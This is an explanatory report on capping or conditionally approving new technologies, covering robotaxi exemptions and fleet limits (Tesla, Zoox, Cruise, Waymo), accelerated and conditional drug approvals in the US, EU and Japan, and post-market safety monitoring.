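Tesla has not waited for the new standards. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, plans to build millions of Cybercabs, which are robotaxis without a steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. An exemption would allow only 2,500 a year, but Tesla maintains that the car complies with the current standards and doesn't need one, according to Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026).

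US law lets a car manufacturer certify that its own vehicles meet federal safety standards without asking NHTSA first, and NHTSA checks afterwards. On 3 September 2026 Tesla began commercial service in Austin, Texas, with a small number of Cybercabs. It told NHTSA that it had certified them and planned to expand gradually to more vehicles and places.

NHTSA opened an audit the same day. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) estimates that the audit covers 1,000 vehicles, nearly ten times Zoox's fleet in July, though far fewer were carrying passengers. The agency wanted to know what tests and data Tesla had relied on, and whether it had decided that some standards did not apply to the car. Morrison, the agency's administrator, said NHTSA supported automated vehicles but had to make sure companies followed the law. The existing standards remained in force while the agency rewrote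 them.

A week later, on 10 September, NHTSA issued a special order requiring Tesla to answer 21 requests under oath. Failure to answer fully and truthfully could cost the company up to $139 million, according to *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell* (Lambert, 2026). In one request, NHTSA asks which standards Tesla considers inapplicable to a car with no driver. Lambert expects Tesla to argue mainly that some standards do not apply because they were written for human drivers, not for a car that does all the driving.

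The theory is more plausible for some standards than for others. A rule about the driver's view arguably has no purpose if there is no driver. But under the brake standard, "the service brakes shall be activated by means of a foot control", which is hard to read as optional. NHTSA also asked whether Tesla had fitted temporary controls to certify the car. If it had, removing them might break a separate rule against disabling required safety equipment, according to *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026).

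The order gave Tesla until 30 September to reply. Tesla asked for another eight weeks, and NHTSA gave it until 30 October. Rivers reported that Tesla had replied by 6 November, but the public version of its reply was one sentence: "The entirety of this file is confidential business information." NHTSA can read the full reply, but the public cannot tell which standards Tesla thinks it has met, or how.

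The exemption process is more open. Zoox kept some appendices confidential, but the public record of its application includes its owner's manual, emergency response guide, training for first responders and answers to NHTSA's questions. Tesla's route avoids that disclosure, as well as the cap, public comments and monthly reports.

Zoox had also certified its own vehicle, in July 2022, but in December 2024 NHTSA found that the vehicle apparently did not comply, according to Ashraf (2026), in *US Regulator Grants Exemption For Zoox Vehicles To Be On Road*. In August 2025 NHTSA closed the investigation and gave Zoox an exemption for demonstrations, on condition that it removed the statements of compliance from its vehicles. That exemption was much narrower than the current one, because it covered only the vehicles on an attached list and did not allow Zoox to charge for rides, according to NHTSA's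 letter to the company.

Such exemptions are normally for small projects. From 2016 to 2025, NHTSA issued them for more than 460 imported driverless vehicles, roughly a dozen for each of about 40 applicants. Over four years, Zoox went from certifying its own vehicle, to a short list of permitted vehicles, to a cap of 2,500 a year. For most of that time, it could not run a paid service with the vehicle.

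NHTSA has moved faster against Tesla than it did against Zoox, whose certification stood for more than two years before the agency reached its findings. Delay could still help Tesla. If the Cybercab inquiry takes that long, NHTSA may by then have rewritten the brake standard and most of the others in dispute. Cars already built would still have to meet the standards in force when Tesla built them, but later cars might comply without changes. If NHTSA rejects the certification sooner, Tesla would have to add the missing equipment, apply for an exemption and accept the cap, or stop production until the standards change.

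### Attempts to raise the limit

Members of Congress have been trying to raise the limit since 2017. In September that year the House of Representatives passed the SELF DRIVE Act, which would have allowed each manufacturer 25,000 exempt vehicles in the first year, 50,000 in the second and 100,000 in the third. A Senate committee approved a bill with lower limits, the AV START Act, which started at 15,000 and reached 80,000 in the third year. The full Senate never voted on it, and the limit stayed at 2,500.

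In 2026 a new version of the SELF DRIVE Act in the House proposed a limit of 90,000 vehicles a year. The bill had not become law by the time of the Zoox grant, and Baker Donelson described efforts in Congress to update vehicle regulation as apparently stalled. A separate House draft, the BUILD 250 Act of May 2026, deals with driverless trucks. Its main requirement is instead a safety case showing that the truck is at least as safe as one with a human driver.

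A limit of 90,000 would be 36 times the present one. At the 50,000 miles per vehicle assumed earlier, data from 90,000 vehicles could show a 20% improvement in the death rate in about three years, compared with more than a century for 2,500. But if the vehicles were only as safe as human drivers, about 50 people a year would die in their crashes. The case for such a limit is much stronger if data from a smaller fleet first show that it does not injure people more often than human drivers do.

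The 2017 House bill would have raised its limit on a fixed schedule. A manufacturer's allowance would have doubled in the second year and again in the third, whether or not its first vehicles had driven well. A fixed schedule is simpler for a company to plan around, but it gives up the main advantage of raising a limit in stages, which is that each increase can depend on how the earlier vehicles performed.

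NHTSA's new standards may now matter more than the debate in Congress over the limit. If the agency completes them, manufacturers of driverless vehicles will seldom need an exemption, so it will matter little whether the limit is 2,500 or 90,000.

### The Cruise fleet cut

States can limit fleets too, and California has done so even though its law sets no maximum number of vehicles. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues the permits that driverless cars need, and the state's utilities commission decides whether they may carry paying passengers. On 10 August 2023, the commission let Cruise and Waymo expand throughout San Francisco with no limit on the number of cars.

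A week later a Cruise car with a passenger inside collided with a fire engine on its way to an emergency. The next day the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet while the agency investigated recent incidents. Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 driverless cars during the day and 150 at night.

The DMV had acted within a day, and its separate limits for day and night partly accounted for exposure, since the streets are busier by day. But it called the cut a request and tied its end to the completion of the DMV's investigation. It published no crash rate that Cruise had to reach, so the company could not know in advance what safety record would restore its fleet, and the public could not check whether Cruise had achieved it.

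The smaller fleet was still operating on 2 October, when a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. According to the DMV, the company had at first shown officials video that ended before the dragging. Cruise disputed that account.

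Cruise soon stopped driverless operations across the country. In November it recalled 950 cars to change how they responded after a crash, and in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business.

If each car drives as far as before, halving a fleet roughly halves the chance of a rare event like this one in any given month, but it does not correct the fault. The August cut followed a collision with a fire engine, and no one then had reason to check whether a car would drive off with a person underneath it. When one did, that single case was enough to identify the fault, but only because officials eventually saw the whole video. A cap meant to produce information depends on the company handing over all of it, and the DMV's power to suspend the permits gave Cruise's successors a strong reason to do so.

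### What Waymo's larger fleet has shown

Waymo's fleet grew without a federal cap and has produced far more evidence than any exempt fleet. Its researchers compared the crash rate over 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with rates for human drivers on similar types of road in the same cities. They adjusted the human rates for where in each city the Waymo cars drove.

Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or death than the human benchmark, with a 95% confidence interval from 39% to 99%. The interval is wide because such crashes are rare, but it lies well above zero, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The cars also had 96% fewer collisions with other vehicles at intersections that caused any injury, with an interval from 87% to 99%, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

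These researchers work for the company, and the benchmark depends on choices about which human crashes to count and how to allow for unreported ones. Even a 39% reduction in serious injuries, the bottom of the interval, would be a large improvement. The mileage is too low to compare death rates, because human drivers would cause less than one death on average over 56.7 million miles at the national rate.

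Cars with a low average crash rate can still handle some situations badly. Waymo was reporting large reductions in injuries when its cars' problems with floods, emergency scenes and the San Francisco power cut became known. Both findings can be true because these situations make up a small part of the cars' driving. A regulator that looked only at the injury rate might have been right about injuries and lifted a cap on Waymo while the cars continued to get in firefighters' way.

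The federal cap would not prevent Zoox from collecting evidence on a similar scale. At 50,000 miles per vehicle a year, its 105 robotaxis would need nearly 11 years to drive 56.7 million miles, but a fleet of 2,500 would need less than six months. The main obstacle for now is that Zoox has not built that many vehicles. Waymo's good results are little evidence about Zoox's or Tesla's driving systems, which use different sensors and software.

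## Conditional approval of medicines and devices

Conditional approval limits which patients a drug is for, how long it may stay on sale without better evidence, or both. Within those limits, the number of people who take it depends on doctors, insurers and how common the disease is. Medicines regulators seldom cap the number of patients, whereas NHTSA capped the number of vehicles for Zoox.

Patients with a fatal disease may not live long enough to benefit from a drug if the regulator waits for a trial that measures survival. Early approval gives them the drug sooner, but the drug may not work.

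### Accelerated approval in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has run its accelerated approval programme since 1992, according to BioSpace's *When Are Confirmatory Trials ‘Underway’* (2025). For ordinary approval, a company must usually show that patients live longer, feel better or function better. For accelerated approval, it can rely on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement reasonably likely to predict such a benefit. In cancer, this is often tumour shrinkage, which shows up within months.

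A surrogate endpoint stands in for the outcome of interest, much as a count of crashes can stand in for a count of deaths. Either measure can improve while the outcome does not. For example, a drug may shrink tumours for a while without extending patients' lives.

The company must therefore run a confirmatory trial to test whether the predicted benefit is real. If it is, FDA converts the approval to an ordinary one. If the trial fails, or the company does not pursue it with due diligence, FDA may withdraw the drug, according to Crowell & Moring's *New Draft Guidance From FDA Explains When an Accelerated Approval Trial Is “Underway”*.

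Withdrawal used to be slow if the company objected. FDA approved Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature birth, in 2011. A confirmatory trial of about 1,700 women found no benefit in 2019, and FDA proposed withdrawing the drug in 2020. The company contested the proposal, and Makena stayed on the market until April 2023.

Crowell & Moring note that some companies had not finalised a confirmatory trial protocol or enrolled a single patient more than a year after approval. Congress responded in December 2022 with the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act (FDORA), which lets FDA require a confirmatory trial to be underway before it approves the drug, or within a set time afterwards. FDA can also specify enrolment targets, the study protocol and a completion date, according to FDA Law Blog's *When is a confirmatory trial underway or conducted with due diligence enough* (2025).

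An early start matters because patients have less reason to join a trial that might give them a placebo once they can get the drug from their own doctor. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance generally counts a trial as underway once it has begun enrolling patients and has a realistic completion date, although BioSpace thought the guidance left much room for interpretation.

FDORA also created a faster procedure for withdrawal, though it is still fairly elaborate. FDA must invite public comments and publish its responses to them, according to The FDA Group, a consultancy. It also intends to convene an advisory committee whenever it considers a withdrawal, according to Citeline's *Accelerated Approval*.

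None of these powers limits sales, because an enrolment target applies only to patients inside the trial.

FDA has since proposed another route, for treatments tailored to one patient's genetic mutation. In November 2025 Vinay Prasad and Martin Makary, then two of the agency's leaders, outlined a "plausible mechanism pathway". If a company succeeded with several such patients in a row, FDA could license its general method. The company would then keep collecting data on whether the benefits lasted and whether unexpected harms appeared. Each version of the treatment might have only one patient, so nobody could run a conventional confirmatory trial of it.

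### How the confirmatory trials turned out

The US health department's inspector general reviewed the accelerated approval programme in 2022. Of 278 approvals, 104 had incomplete confirmatory trials, and 35 of those had at least one trial past its original completion date. From 2018 to 2021, the public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid spent more than $18 billion on 18 drugs whose trials were late.

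*Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (2024), by Ian Liu, Aaron Kesselheim and Edward Cliff, covers 46 uses approved from 2013 to 2017, each with more than five years of follow-up.

| Outcome for the 46 uses | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmatory trial showed longer survival or better quality of life | 20 | 43% |
| Converted to ordinary approval | 29 | 63% |
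| Withdrawn | 10 | 22% |
| Still unresolved | 7 | 15% |

At least nine uses gained ordinary approval without a trial that showed patients living longer or better. The FDA often accepted a different surrogate, such as the time before the cancer grew. That may be reasonable if the second surrogate is more reliable than the first, but it makes conversion to ordinary approval weaker evidence of benefit than it sounds.

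Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff found that failed drugs left the market faster over the period, with the typical time from approval to withdrawal falling from 9.9 years for uses approved in 2013 to 3.6 years for those approved in 2017. Some failures are to be expected, because the programme exists to approve drugs that are not certain to succeed. The harm from these failures is harder to judge, since nobody has to count the patients who took a failed drug before it was withdrawn.

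More recent cases suggest that waits of five or six years for confirmatory results are still common. In November 2025 Sarepta Therapeutics reported that a confirmatory trial of two of its drugs for Duchenne muscular dystrophy had missed its main goal. FDA had conditionally approved one in 2019 and the other in 2021. Sarepta kept both on sale and said it would still ask FDA for ordinary approval.

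Companies withdrew the lymphoma use of Xpovio in April 2026 and both uses of another cancer drug, Tazverik, in June, according to IntuitionLabs' *Accelerated approval confirmatory trial status 2026* (2026). All three uses had been approved in 2020. Tazverik's withdrawal followed a safety signal in the trial meant to confirm its benefit.

### Renewable permission in Europe

The European Union's conditional marketing authorisation applies to medicines that meet an unmet medical need. *Commission Regulation (EC) No 507/2006* (2006) lets the company supply less complete data than usual, but requires it to finish existing studies or run new ones to confirm that the benefits outweigh the risks.

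A conditional authorisation lasts one year. According to PPRI's *Conditional marketing authorisation*, the regulator publishes the company's obligations and their deadlines, and the company must apply for renewal and submit an interim report on those obligations at least six months before the authorisation expires. A committee of the European Medicines Agency (EMA) then recommends whether to renew the authorisation, let it lapse or grant a standard one. In April 2026, for example, the European Commission granted a one-year authorisation to Ojemda, a drug for a type of brain tumour in children, according to The Brussels Times' *Conditional drug approval marks pivotal moment in new EU health assessments* (2026).

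In the US, the drug stays on sale unless FDA acts, whereas in Europe its authorisation must be renewed every year. The European approach should make it easier to remove a drug that does not work, but renewals can continue for a long time. Translarna, another Duchenne drug, received a conditional authorisation in 2014. Later trials failed to confirm its benefit and EMA's committee repeatedly advised against renewal, but the Commission did not end the authorisation until March 2025.

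A new EU pharmaceutical law will enter into force on 23 December 2026. Most of its provisions will apply only from December 2028, according to EPTRI's *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026).

### Time-limited approval in Japan

Japan has a separate scheme for regenerative products, such as cell and gene therapies. According to the country's Pharmaceuticals and Medical Devices Agency (PMDA), the law allows approval for up to seven years if a product varies from batch to batch, is predicted to work, and is not predicted to do so much harm that it has no value. The company must apply again before the approval expires.

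The first product in the scheme was HeartSheet, a treatment for heart failure. Surgeons attached sheets of cells grown from the patient's thigh muscle to the heart. Japan approved it in September 2015 for five years. Its maker, Terumo, had to follow every patient who received it and compare them with similar patients who did not. Contracts with hospitals took longer than expected and enrolment was slow, so in 2019 the government extended the approval period to eight years.

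PMDA's *Report on the Deliberation Results* (2024) describes Terumo's findings. Surgeons took muscle from 60 patients for the main analysis, but only 49 received the sheets, mostly because cells from nine patients did not meet the product's specifications. The comparison group had 102 patients.

About 20% of the HeartSheet patients died, compared with 28% of the comparison group. But the HeartSheet patients were about ten years younger on average. After adjustment for such differences, their rate of death from heart disease was 1.9 times as high, with a 95% interval from 0.8 to 4.4. The evidence was consistent with anything from a 20% reduction in that rate to more than a fourfold increase. The result did rule out the far larger benefit that Terumo had planned the study around, a rise in two-year survival from 75% to 95%.

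After a year, doctors placed 26% of HeartSheet patients in the two most severe classes of heart failure, compared with 65% of the comparison group. This classification depends on patients' symptoms, and everyone knew who had received the sheets. The measured pumping strength of HeartSheet patients' hearts did not improve more than the comparison group's. If the regulator had accepted symptoms as the main test, HeartSheet might have passed.

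In July 2024 Japan refused one product full approval. A second, Collategene, had already lost its conditional approval. Data collected after this gene therapy for ulcers caused by blocked arteries went on sale did not reproduce its trial results. Its maker withdrew the application for full approval, and the conditional approval lapsed on 27 June 2024, according to *Panel Backs Full Approval of Spinal Cord Injury Product Stemirac* (Akinai, 2026).

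Stemirac could become the first product in the scheme to win full approval. Its conditional approval in 2018 rested on a single-centre trial of 13 patients with spinal cord injuries, 12 of whom improved by at least one grade. Some patients recover partly without treatment and the trial had no comparison group, so it could not show how much of the improvement was due to the cells. Its maker, Nipro, then compared 90 treated patients with 179 others, and a government panel backed full approval on 15 October 2026. Akinai noted that neither the panel nor Nipro had published the results by 18 October.

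As of March 2026, five more products were still being evaluated, with deadlines from 2028 to 2032. Japan approved two of them that month, the world's first treatments made from induced pluripotent stem cells, which scientists produce by reprogramming ordinary cells. Sumitomo Pharma plans to study one of the two, a Parkinson's disease treatment called Amchepry, in a trial at seven centres with two years of follow-up, according to Adnkronos' *Japan OKs World’s 1st iPS Cell-Based Products* (2026).

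A trial of that kind limits the number of patients in practice, because few hospitals can do the procedure. The survey covering all HeartSheet patients similarly enrolled only 67 people. But Japan's law doesn't cap the number of patients, so a product that was easier to make and give could reach thousands of people within the seven years.

| Instrument | What it restricts | Time limit | Maximum number of patients |
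|---|---|---|---|
| US accelerated approval | Approved use; evidence still owed | None | None |
| EU conditional authorisation | Approved use; evidence still owed | One year, renewable | None |
| Japanese time-limited approval | Approved use; evidence still owed | Up to seven years, extendable | None |
| US humanitarian device exemption | Rarity of the condition; profit | None | None |
| US restricted distribution | Who may prescribe, supply and receive the drug | None | None |

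### Devices for rare conditions

The humanitarian device exemption comes closest to a cap, but its threshold of 8,000 refers to the number of people in the United States who have or develop the condition each year, not the number who receive the device.

A maker usually may not profit from such a device. FDA makes exceptions for devices that treat children, and for adult devices if the condition does not occur in children or a children's version would be infeasible or unsafe. The annual limit on profitable sales applies only to these devices. Hospitals can use a device with a humanitarian exemption only under an ethics board's oversight, according to RAPS's *FDA amends humanitarian device exemption*.

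In return, the maker has to show that the device poses no unreasonable risk, but it does not have to prove, then or later, that the device works. This exemption allows for conditions that may be too rare for a proper trial, whereas accelerated approval is based on the assumption that a company can eventually run one.

The rarity of a condition also limits what anyone can learn about a device's safety. If all 8,000 people with a condition received a device in one year and none suffered a particular injury, the 95% upper bound on that injury's rate would still be about 1 in 2,700. Most devices will reach only a fraction of those people, which leaves the upper bound even higher.

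### Natalizumab and restricted distribution

FDA can control how each patient gets a drug instead of limiting the number of patients. The best-known example is natalizumab, sold as Tysabri, which treats multiple sclerosis. FDA gave it accelerated approval in November 2004 based on one year of trial data. Three months later its makers, Biogen Idec and Elan, took it off the market because patients in trials had developed progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), a brain infection that is often fatal.

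The companies then searched for further cases among people who had taken the drug in trials. Tarek Yousry and colleagues (2006) reported the results in *Evaluation of Patients Treated with Natalizumab for Progressive Multifocal Leukoencephalopathy*. They examined 3,116 patients, found no cases beyond the three already known, and put the risk at about 1 in 1,000 after roughly 18 months of treatment. Because there were so few cases, the 95% confidence interval was wide, from 0.2 to 2.8 per 1,000.

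Three cases of PML were enough to cause concern because the disease is extremely rare in people with healthy immune systems. If natalizumab had instead caused three extra heart attacks, probably nobody would have noticed.

Many patients wanted the drug back because it reduced relapses considerably. The FDA allowed it to return in June 2006 under a programme called TOUCH. Only registered doctors, pharmacies and infusion centres could handle natalizumab, and only registered patients could receive it. Doctors had to check each patient for signs of PML three and six months after the first infusion, and every six months after that. A law passed in 2007 gave the FDA general authority to require such programmes, known as risk evaluation and mitigation strategies.

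TOUCH did not limit how many patients could register. By February 2012, about 99,600 people worldwide had taken natalizumab since it went on sale, and 212 of them had developed PML, according to Gary Bloomgren and colleagues (2012) in *Risk of Natalizumab-Associated Progressive Multifocal Leukoencephalopathy*. That rate, 2.1 per 1,000, was within the earlier interval.

The larger number of cases also showed who was at risk. Patients without antibodies to the virus that causes PML had a risk of at most about 0.09 per 1,000. For those who had the antibodies, had previously taken drugs that suppress the immune system, and had been on natalizumab for two to four years, the risk was 11 per 1,000, more than 100 times as high. Doctors could now test for antibodies and steer high-risk patients to other treatments.

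The first three cases of progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML) could not have shown who could take natalizumab fairly safely. When the drug returned to the market, FDA restricted it to use on its own, partly because both of the multiple sclerosis patients with PML had also been taking interferon. Cases later appeared in patients taking natalizumab alone. A small cap on the number of patients would have spared many people PML, but it would also have delayed the discovery of who could take the drug fairly safely, and denied it to patients who benefited.

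### Elevidys

Elevidys is a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, an inherited disease that gradually destroys muscle and mostly affects boys. A single infusion uses a modified virus to deliver a shortened version of the gene patients lack. The treatment costs $3.2 million, according to Reuters' *US FDA adds strongest warning to Sarepta’s Elevidys after fatal liver injuries* (2025).

FDA gave Elevidys accelerated approval in June 2023 for boys aged four and five who could walk, based on a surrogate endpoint, the amount of the shortened protein in their muscles. Later that year the confirmatory trial missed its main goal because treated boys did not score significantly better than boys given a placebo on a test of movement. FDA nevertheless widened the approval in June 2024. Peter Marks, then head of the agency's centre for biological products, overruled reviewers, citing better results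 on some secondary measures. The treatment received ordinary approval for patients aged four or over who could walk and accelerated approval for those who could not.

The second group was older and heavier on average. Because the dose depends on body weight, they generally received more of the virus. FDA set no limit on how many of them Sarepta could treat while it learned whether the larger doses were safe.

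In March 2025 Sarepta reported that a teenager had died of acute liver failure after treatment, and in June it reported a second such death. Neither patient could walk, and both were hospitalized less than two months after the infusion. In June the company suspended US shipments for patients who could not walk, according to FDA (2025). By then it had treated more than 900 people, about 140 of whom could not walk.

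In July news emerged of a third death from liver failure, in a trial of a different Sarepta gene therapy that used the same type of virus. FDA asked the company to stop all shipments of Elevidys. Sarepta at first refused, then agreed to a pause, and about a week later FDA allowed it to resume shipments for patients who could walk.

On 14 November 2025 the FDA added a boxed warning, its most prominent kind, to Elevidys and withdrew approval for patients who cannot walk. The drug is still approved in the United States for patients aged four or over who can walk. The FDA also ordered a study of 200 patients, with regular liver tests and at least a year of follow-up. Sarepta planned a separate study of whether sirolimus, a drug that suppresses the immune system, reduces the risk, according to Pharmaceutical Technology's *FDA approves Sarepta Elevidys label*.

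Regulators elsewhere reached different conclusions about the benefit of Elevidys. Japan approved it conditionally in May 2025 for patients aged three to seven who can walk, according to PMDA. In July 2025, EMA's committee recommended refusing approval. Pharma Japan reported that Japan also set new pricing rules for conditionally approved products, beginning with Elevidys, after an advisory council backed halving the allowance for profit.

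Two deaths among about 140 patients is a rate of 1.4%, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.2% to 5%. With no deaths from liver failure among the other 760 or so, the upper bound on their rate is 0.4%, or about 1 in 250. This suggests that patients who can walk face a lower risk, plausibly because of the difference in dose, but it does not show that their risk is negligible.

The harm was unusually easy to detect. Liver failure is rare in teenagers, and it came soon after a single infusion on a known date. If Elevidys had caused a few extra deaths from heart failure five years later, investigators would have struggled to distinguish them from deaths caused by Duchenne, which often kills by damaging the heart.

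A cap on how many patients who could not walk received Elevidys would probably have limited the harm without revealing it much sooner. Suppose FDA had allowed 30 of them at first, then required a two-month wait. At a death rate of 1.4%, the chance of seeing a death would have been about 35%. If none occurred, FDA might have lifted the cap and seen the deaths later. FDA knew before the first approval that Elevidys could injure the liver. Milder liver injury is more common than death, so comparing its rate in patients who could and could not walk would have been a better test.

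The FDA's 200-patient study relies on the same approach. If no patient dies of liver failure, the upper bound on the death rate will be 1.5%, about the rate that led the agency to withdraw approval for patients who cannot walk. The liver tests could still make the study informative. Waiting between groups of patients would also have helped, because the treatment cannot be undone. When Sarepta suspended shipments, anyone who had received an infusion in the previous few weeks was still at risk.

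## Safety monitoring after a medicine is approved

Before approval, trials work much like a cap on how many people can take a new medicine. Normally only trial participants can take it, each trial enrols a fixed number of people, and the company needs results from one trial to justify the next. Ordinary approval removes this limit all at once. After that, regulators rely on finding harms among the public quickly enough to act on them.

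### Trials as growing exposures

A company usually tests a drug in three phases before approval and studies it in a fourth afterwards. The table gives the typical size of each phase, although sizes vary a great deal. The third column, calculated with the formula given earlier, gives the rarest harm that has a 95% chance of appearing at least once if everyone in the phase receives the drug.

| Phase | Typical number of people | Rarest harm likely to appear | What it can find | What it tends to miss |
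|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20–100, often healthy volunteers | 1 in 7 to 1 in 33 | Immediate reactions and unsafe doses | Harms specific to patients |
| 2 | 100–300 patients | 1 in 33 to 1 in 100 | Common side effects in people with the disease | Anything uncommon or slow |
| 3 | 300–3,000 patients | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | Differences from a control group in common illnesses | Rare harms; harms to people the trial excluded |
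| 4 | Thousands in a study, up to millions in general use | 1 in 1,000 or rarer | Rare and long-term harms | Small increases in common illnesses |

Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine had larger trials than most drugs. An early trial involved 805 people, according to *Counting on COVID-19 Vaccine*, and 21,895 received the vaccine in phase 3. Six weeks after its US release, doctors and pharmacists had given 6.8 million doses, about 300 times the number of people vaccinated in phase 3. By comparison, each new stage of driving in Bishop and colleagues' example was only five times as long as all the driving before it.

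Regulators in Europe, Japan and the United States agreed on a minimum number of people to study for drugs taken for more than six months for conditions that are not life-threatening. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH Topic E 1 Population Exposure* (1995) sets the minimum at about 1,500 people, including 300 to 600 who should take the drug for six months and 100 who should take it for at least a year. According to the guideline, if none of those 100 has a serious reaction, the one-year rate of such reactions is probably no higher than 3%, an estimate based on the rule of three.

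Among 1,500 people, a harm that affects one patient in 1,000 has a 78% chance of appearing at least once, and a harm that affects one in 10,000 has a 14% chance. Under the guideline, trials are not expected to measure harms rarer than 1 in 1,000. The guideline is weakest on harms that develop slowly. If a side effect takes most of a year to develop and affects one patient in 200, there is only a 39% chance that any of the 100 long-term patients will have it.

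The guideline recommends testing more people in some situations, such as when animal studies suggest a late harm, healthy people will take the drug, or the evidence of benefit rests on a surrogate endpoint. According to the guideline, Japan accepted as few as 500 people because it required surveillance after approval. Testing fewer people left more uncertainty at approval. If no cases of a harm occur among 500 people, the upper bound on its rate is 1 in 167, compared with 1 in 500 for the full 1,500.

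### How monitoring works

The oldest method is to collect spontaneous reports. In the United States, the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) takes reports about vaccines from manufacturers, doctors, patients and families. It covers the whole country and can pick up a harm that nobody was looking for. Most of what arrives is minor. Of 13,725 early reports about the Johnson & Johnson vaccine, 97% were not serious, according to CDC's *Safety Monitoring of the Janssen (Johnson & Johnson) COVID-19 Vaccine*. (CDC is the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which runs VAERS with FDA.)

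A report shows that somebody fell ill after a treatment, but not how many others took it and stayed well. Investigators can estimate the total number of people treated (the missing denominator) from sales, but they also have to guess how many cases went unreported and how long people were at risk.

The time at risk can greatly change how the number of reports compares with the normal rate. *Thrombotic Thrombocytopenia after COVID-19 Vaccination* describes 169 reports of a rare clot in the veins that drain the brain, among 34 million Europeans who had received AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine by early April 2021. That is 5 per million, and the normal rate is 2 to 16 per million a year, so according to the review, the number might be no higher than usual. But the vaccine had been in use for only a few months. If people had received it an average of one month before the count, 5 per million would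 correspond to 60 per million a year, well above normal.

Disproportionality analysis compares reports with other reports, so it doesn't require knowing how many people took a drug. Suppose a database holds 400 reports about a new drug, and 20 of them, or 5%, mention liver failure. Of 100,000 reports about all other drugs, 1,000, or 1%, mention it. The proportional reporting ratio is 5% divided by 1%, or 5, which is high enough to investigate. The ratio stays the same even if doctors report only one harm in ten, as long as they underreport every kind of harm equally.

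Reports of side effects often don't reflect a drug's actual risk. News coverage of a possible side effect prompts more reports of it, which raises the ratio. Many reports of a common side effect can also hide a rare one. If the same drug drew another 1,600 reports of headaches, liver failure would make up only 1% of its reports, and the ratio would fall to 1 even though the risk of liver failure hadn't changed.

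Linked health records show who received a drug or vaccine and did not fall ill, as well as who did, so investigators can calculate a true rate of illness and compare it with the rate in similar people. They can repeat the comparison as data arrive, using the sequential tests described earlier. The Vaccine Safety Datalink combines vaccination and treatment records from several large US health organisations and updates them weekly, according to *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception* (Yen, Healy and colleagues, 2016). FDA's Sentinel system does similar work for medicines, using insurance claims and health records. The organisations that hold these data keep them, run FDA's analysis on their own computers and send back summary results.

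Investigators can also use records to look for harm without an untreated group. In a self-controlled case series, they study only people who had both the treatment and the illness, and check whether the illness occurred unusually often soon after the treatment. Each patient is compared with themselves at other times, so lasting differences between patients, such as genes or income, cannot explain the result.

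A registry follows people who receive a particular treatment, which suits drugs with few users and harms that take years to appear. The TOUCH programme for natalizumab was partly a registry. For some drugs, Japan requires the company to register every patient, at least until it has enrolled a set number, as Terumo did for HeartSheet. This gives a known denominator for calculating rates of adverse reactions from the first day. Most new drugs in Japan also go through six months of intensive monitoring after launch. Company staff contact hospitals before delivery, about every two weeks for the first two months, and roughly monthly after that, to remind doctors of the risks and ask about adverse reactions.

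Regulators can also require a phase 4 study as a condition of approval. Some of these studies are the confirmatory trials described in the last section, while others look for a specific harm. But 37 of 110 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2009 to 2012 had no required or agreed new clinical study, according to *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics*.

### How often monitoring finds a problem

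Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017), in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, followed all 222 new drugs and biological products that FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, for a median of 11.7 years. They counted withdrawals for safety reasons, new boxed warnings and FDA safety communications. At least one of these events affected 71 products (32%). Only three of the 123 events were withdrawals.

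The median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years, and for a quarter of the affected products it was six years or more. During that time, doctors could prescribe the product to any number of patients without the new warning.

Some products had more events than others, after adjustment for their other characteristics.

| Characteristic at approval | Rate of later safety events, compared with other products |
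|---|---|
| Treats a psychiatric disease | 3.8 times |
| Accelerated approval | 2.2 times |
| Biological product | 1.9 times |
| Approved close to FDA's deadline | 1.9 times |
| Reviewed in under 200 days | 0.5 times |

Fast review alone does not explain the pattern of safety events, because the products with the shortest reviews had fewer of them. Perhaps the FDA reviewed those products quickly because their data were clear. The higher rate after accelerated approval is expected if the drugs were tested in small trials, which are more likely to miss rare harms, although safety events also depend on how many people take a drug and how closely they are monitored.

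Evidence from cancer drugs suggests that closer study after approval finds more safety problems. Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues (2026), in *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval*, found later safety actions for 36 of 52 drugs (69%), after a median of 2.2 years. This figure is not comparable with Downing's 32%, because it also counts ordinary new warnings on the label. Only six drugs received a new boxed warning, and two left the market for safety reasons. Of the 13 drugs whose required follow-up study included a safety analysis, 12 had a later action, compared with 24 of the 39 whose study did not. FDA may have asked for the analyses because it was already worried about those drugs, which would explain part of the gap.

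*Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs* found a similar pattern among drugs for rare diseases, with label changes for 69% of 214 drugs and new boxed warnings for 4%. Serious risks also seem to be discovered mostly in the early years. In *New Serious Safety Warnings for Targeted Anticancer Agents*, 14 of 37 drugs gained a boxed warning after approval, but for 31 of the 37 the number of boxed warnings did not change after the fifth year. Removals from the market are rarer still. In *US postmarketed drug removals*, Bindel and Seifert (2026) counted 78 drugs that FDA had withdrawn since 1955 and another 88 that their makers had discontinued.

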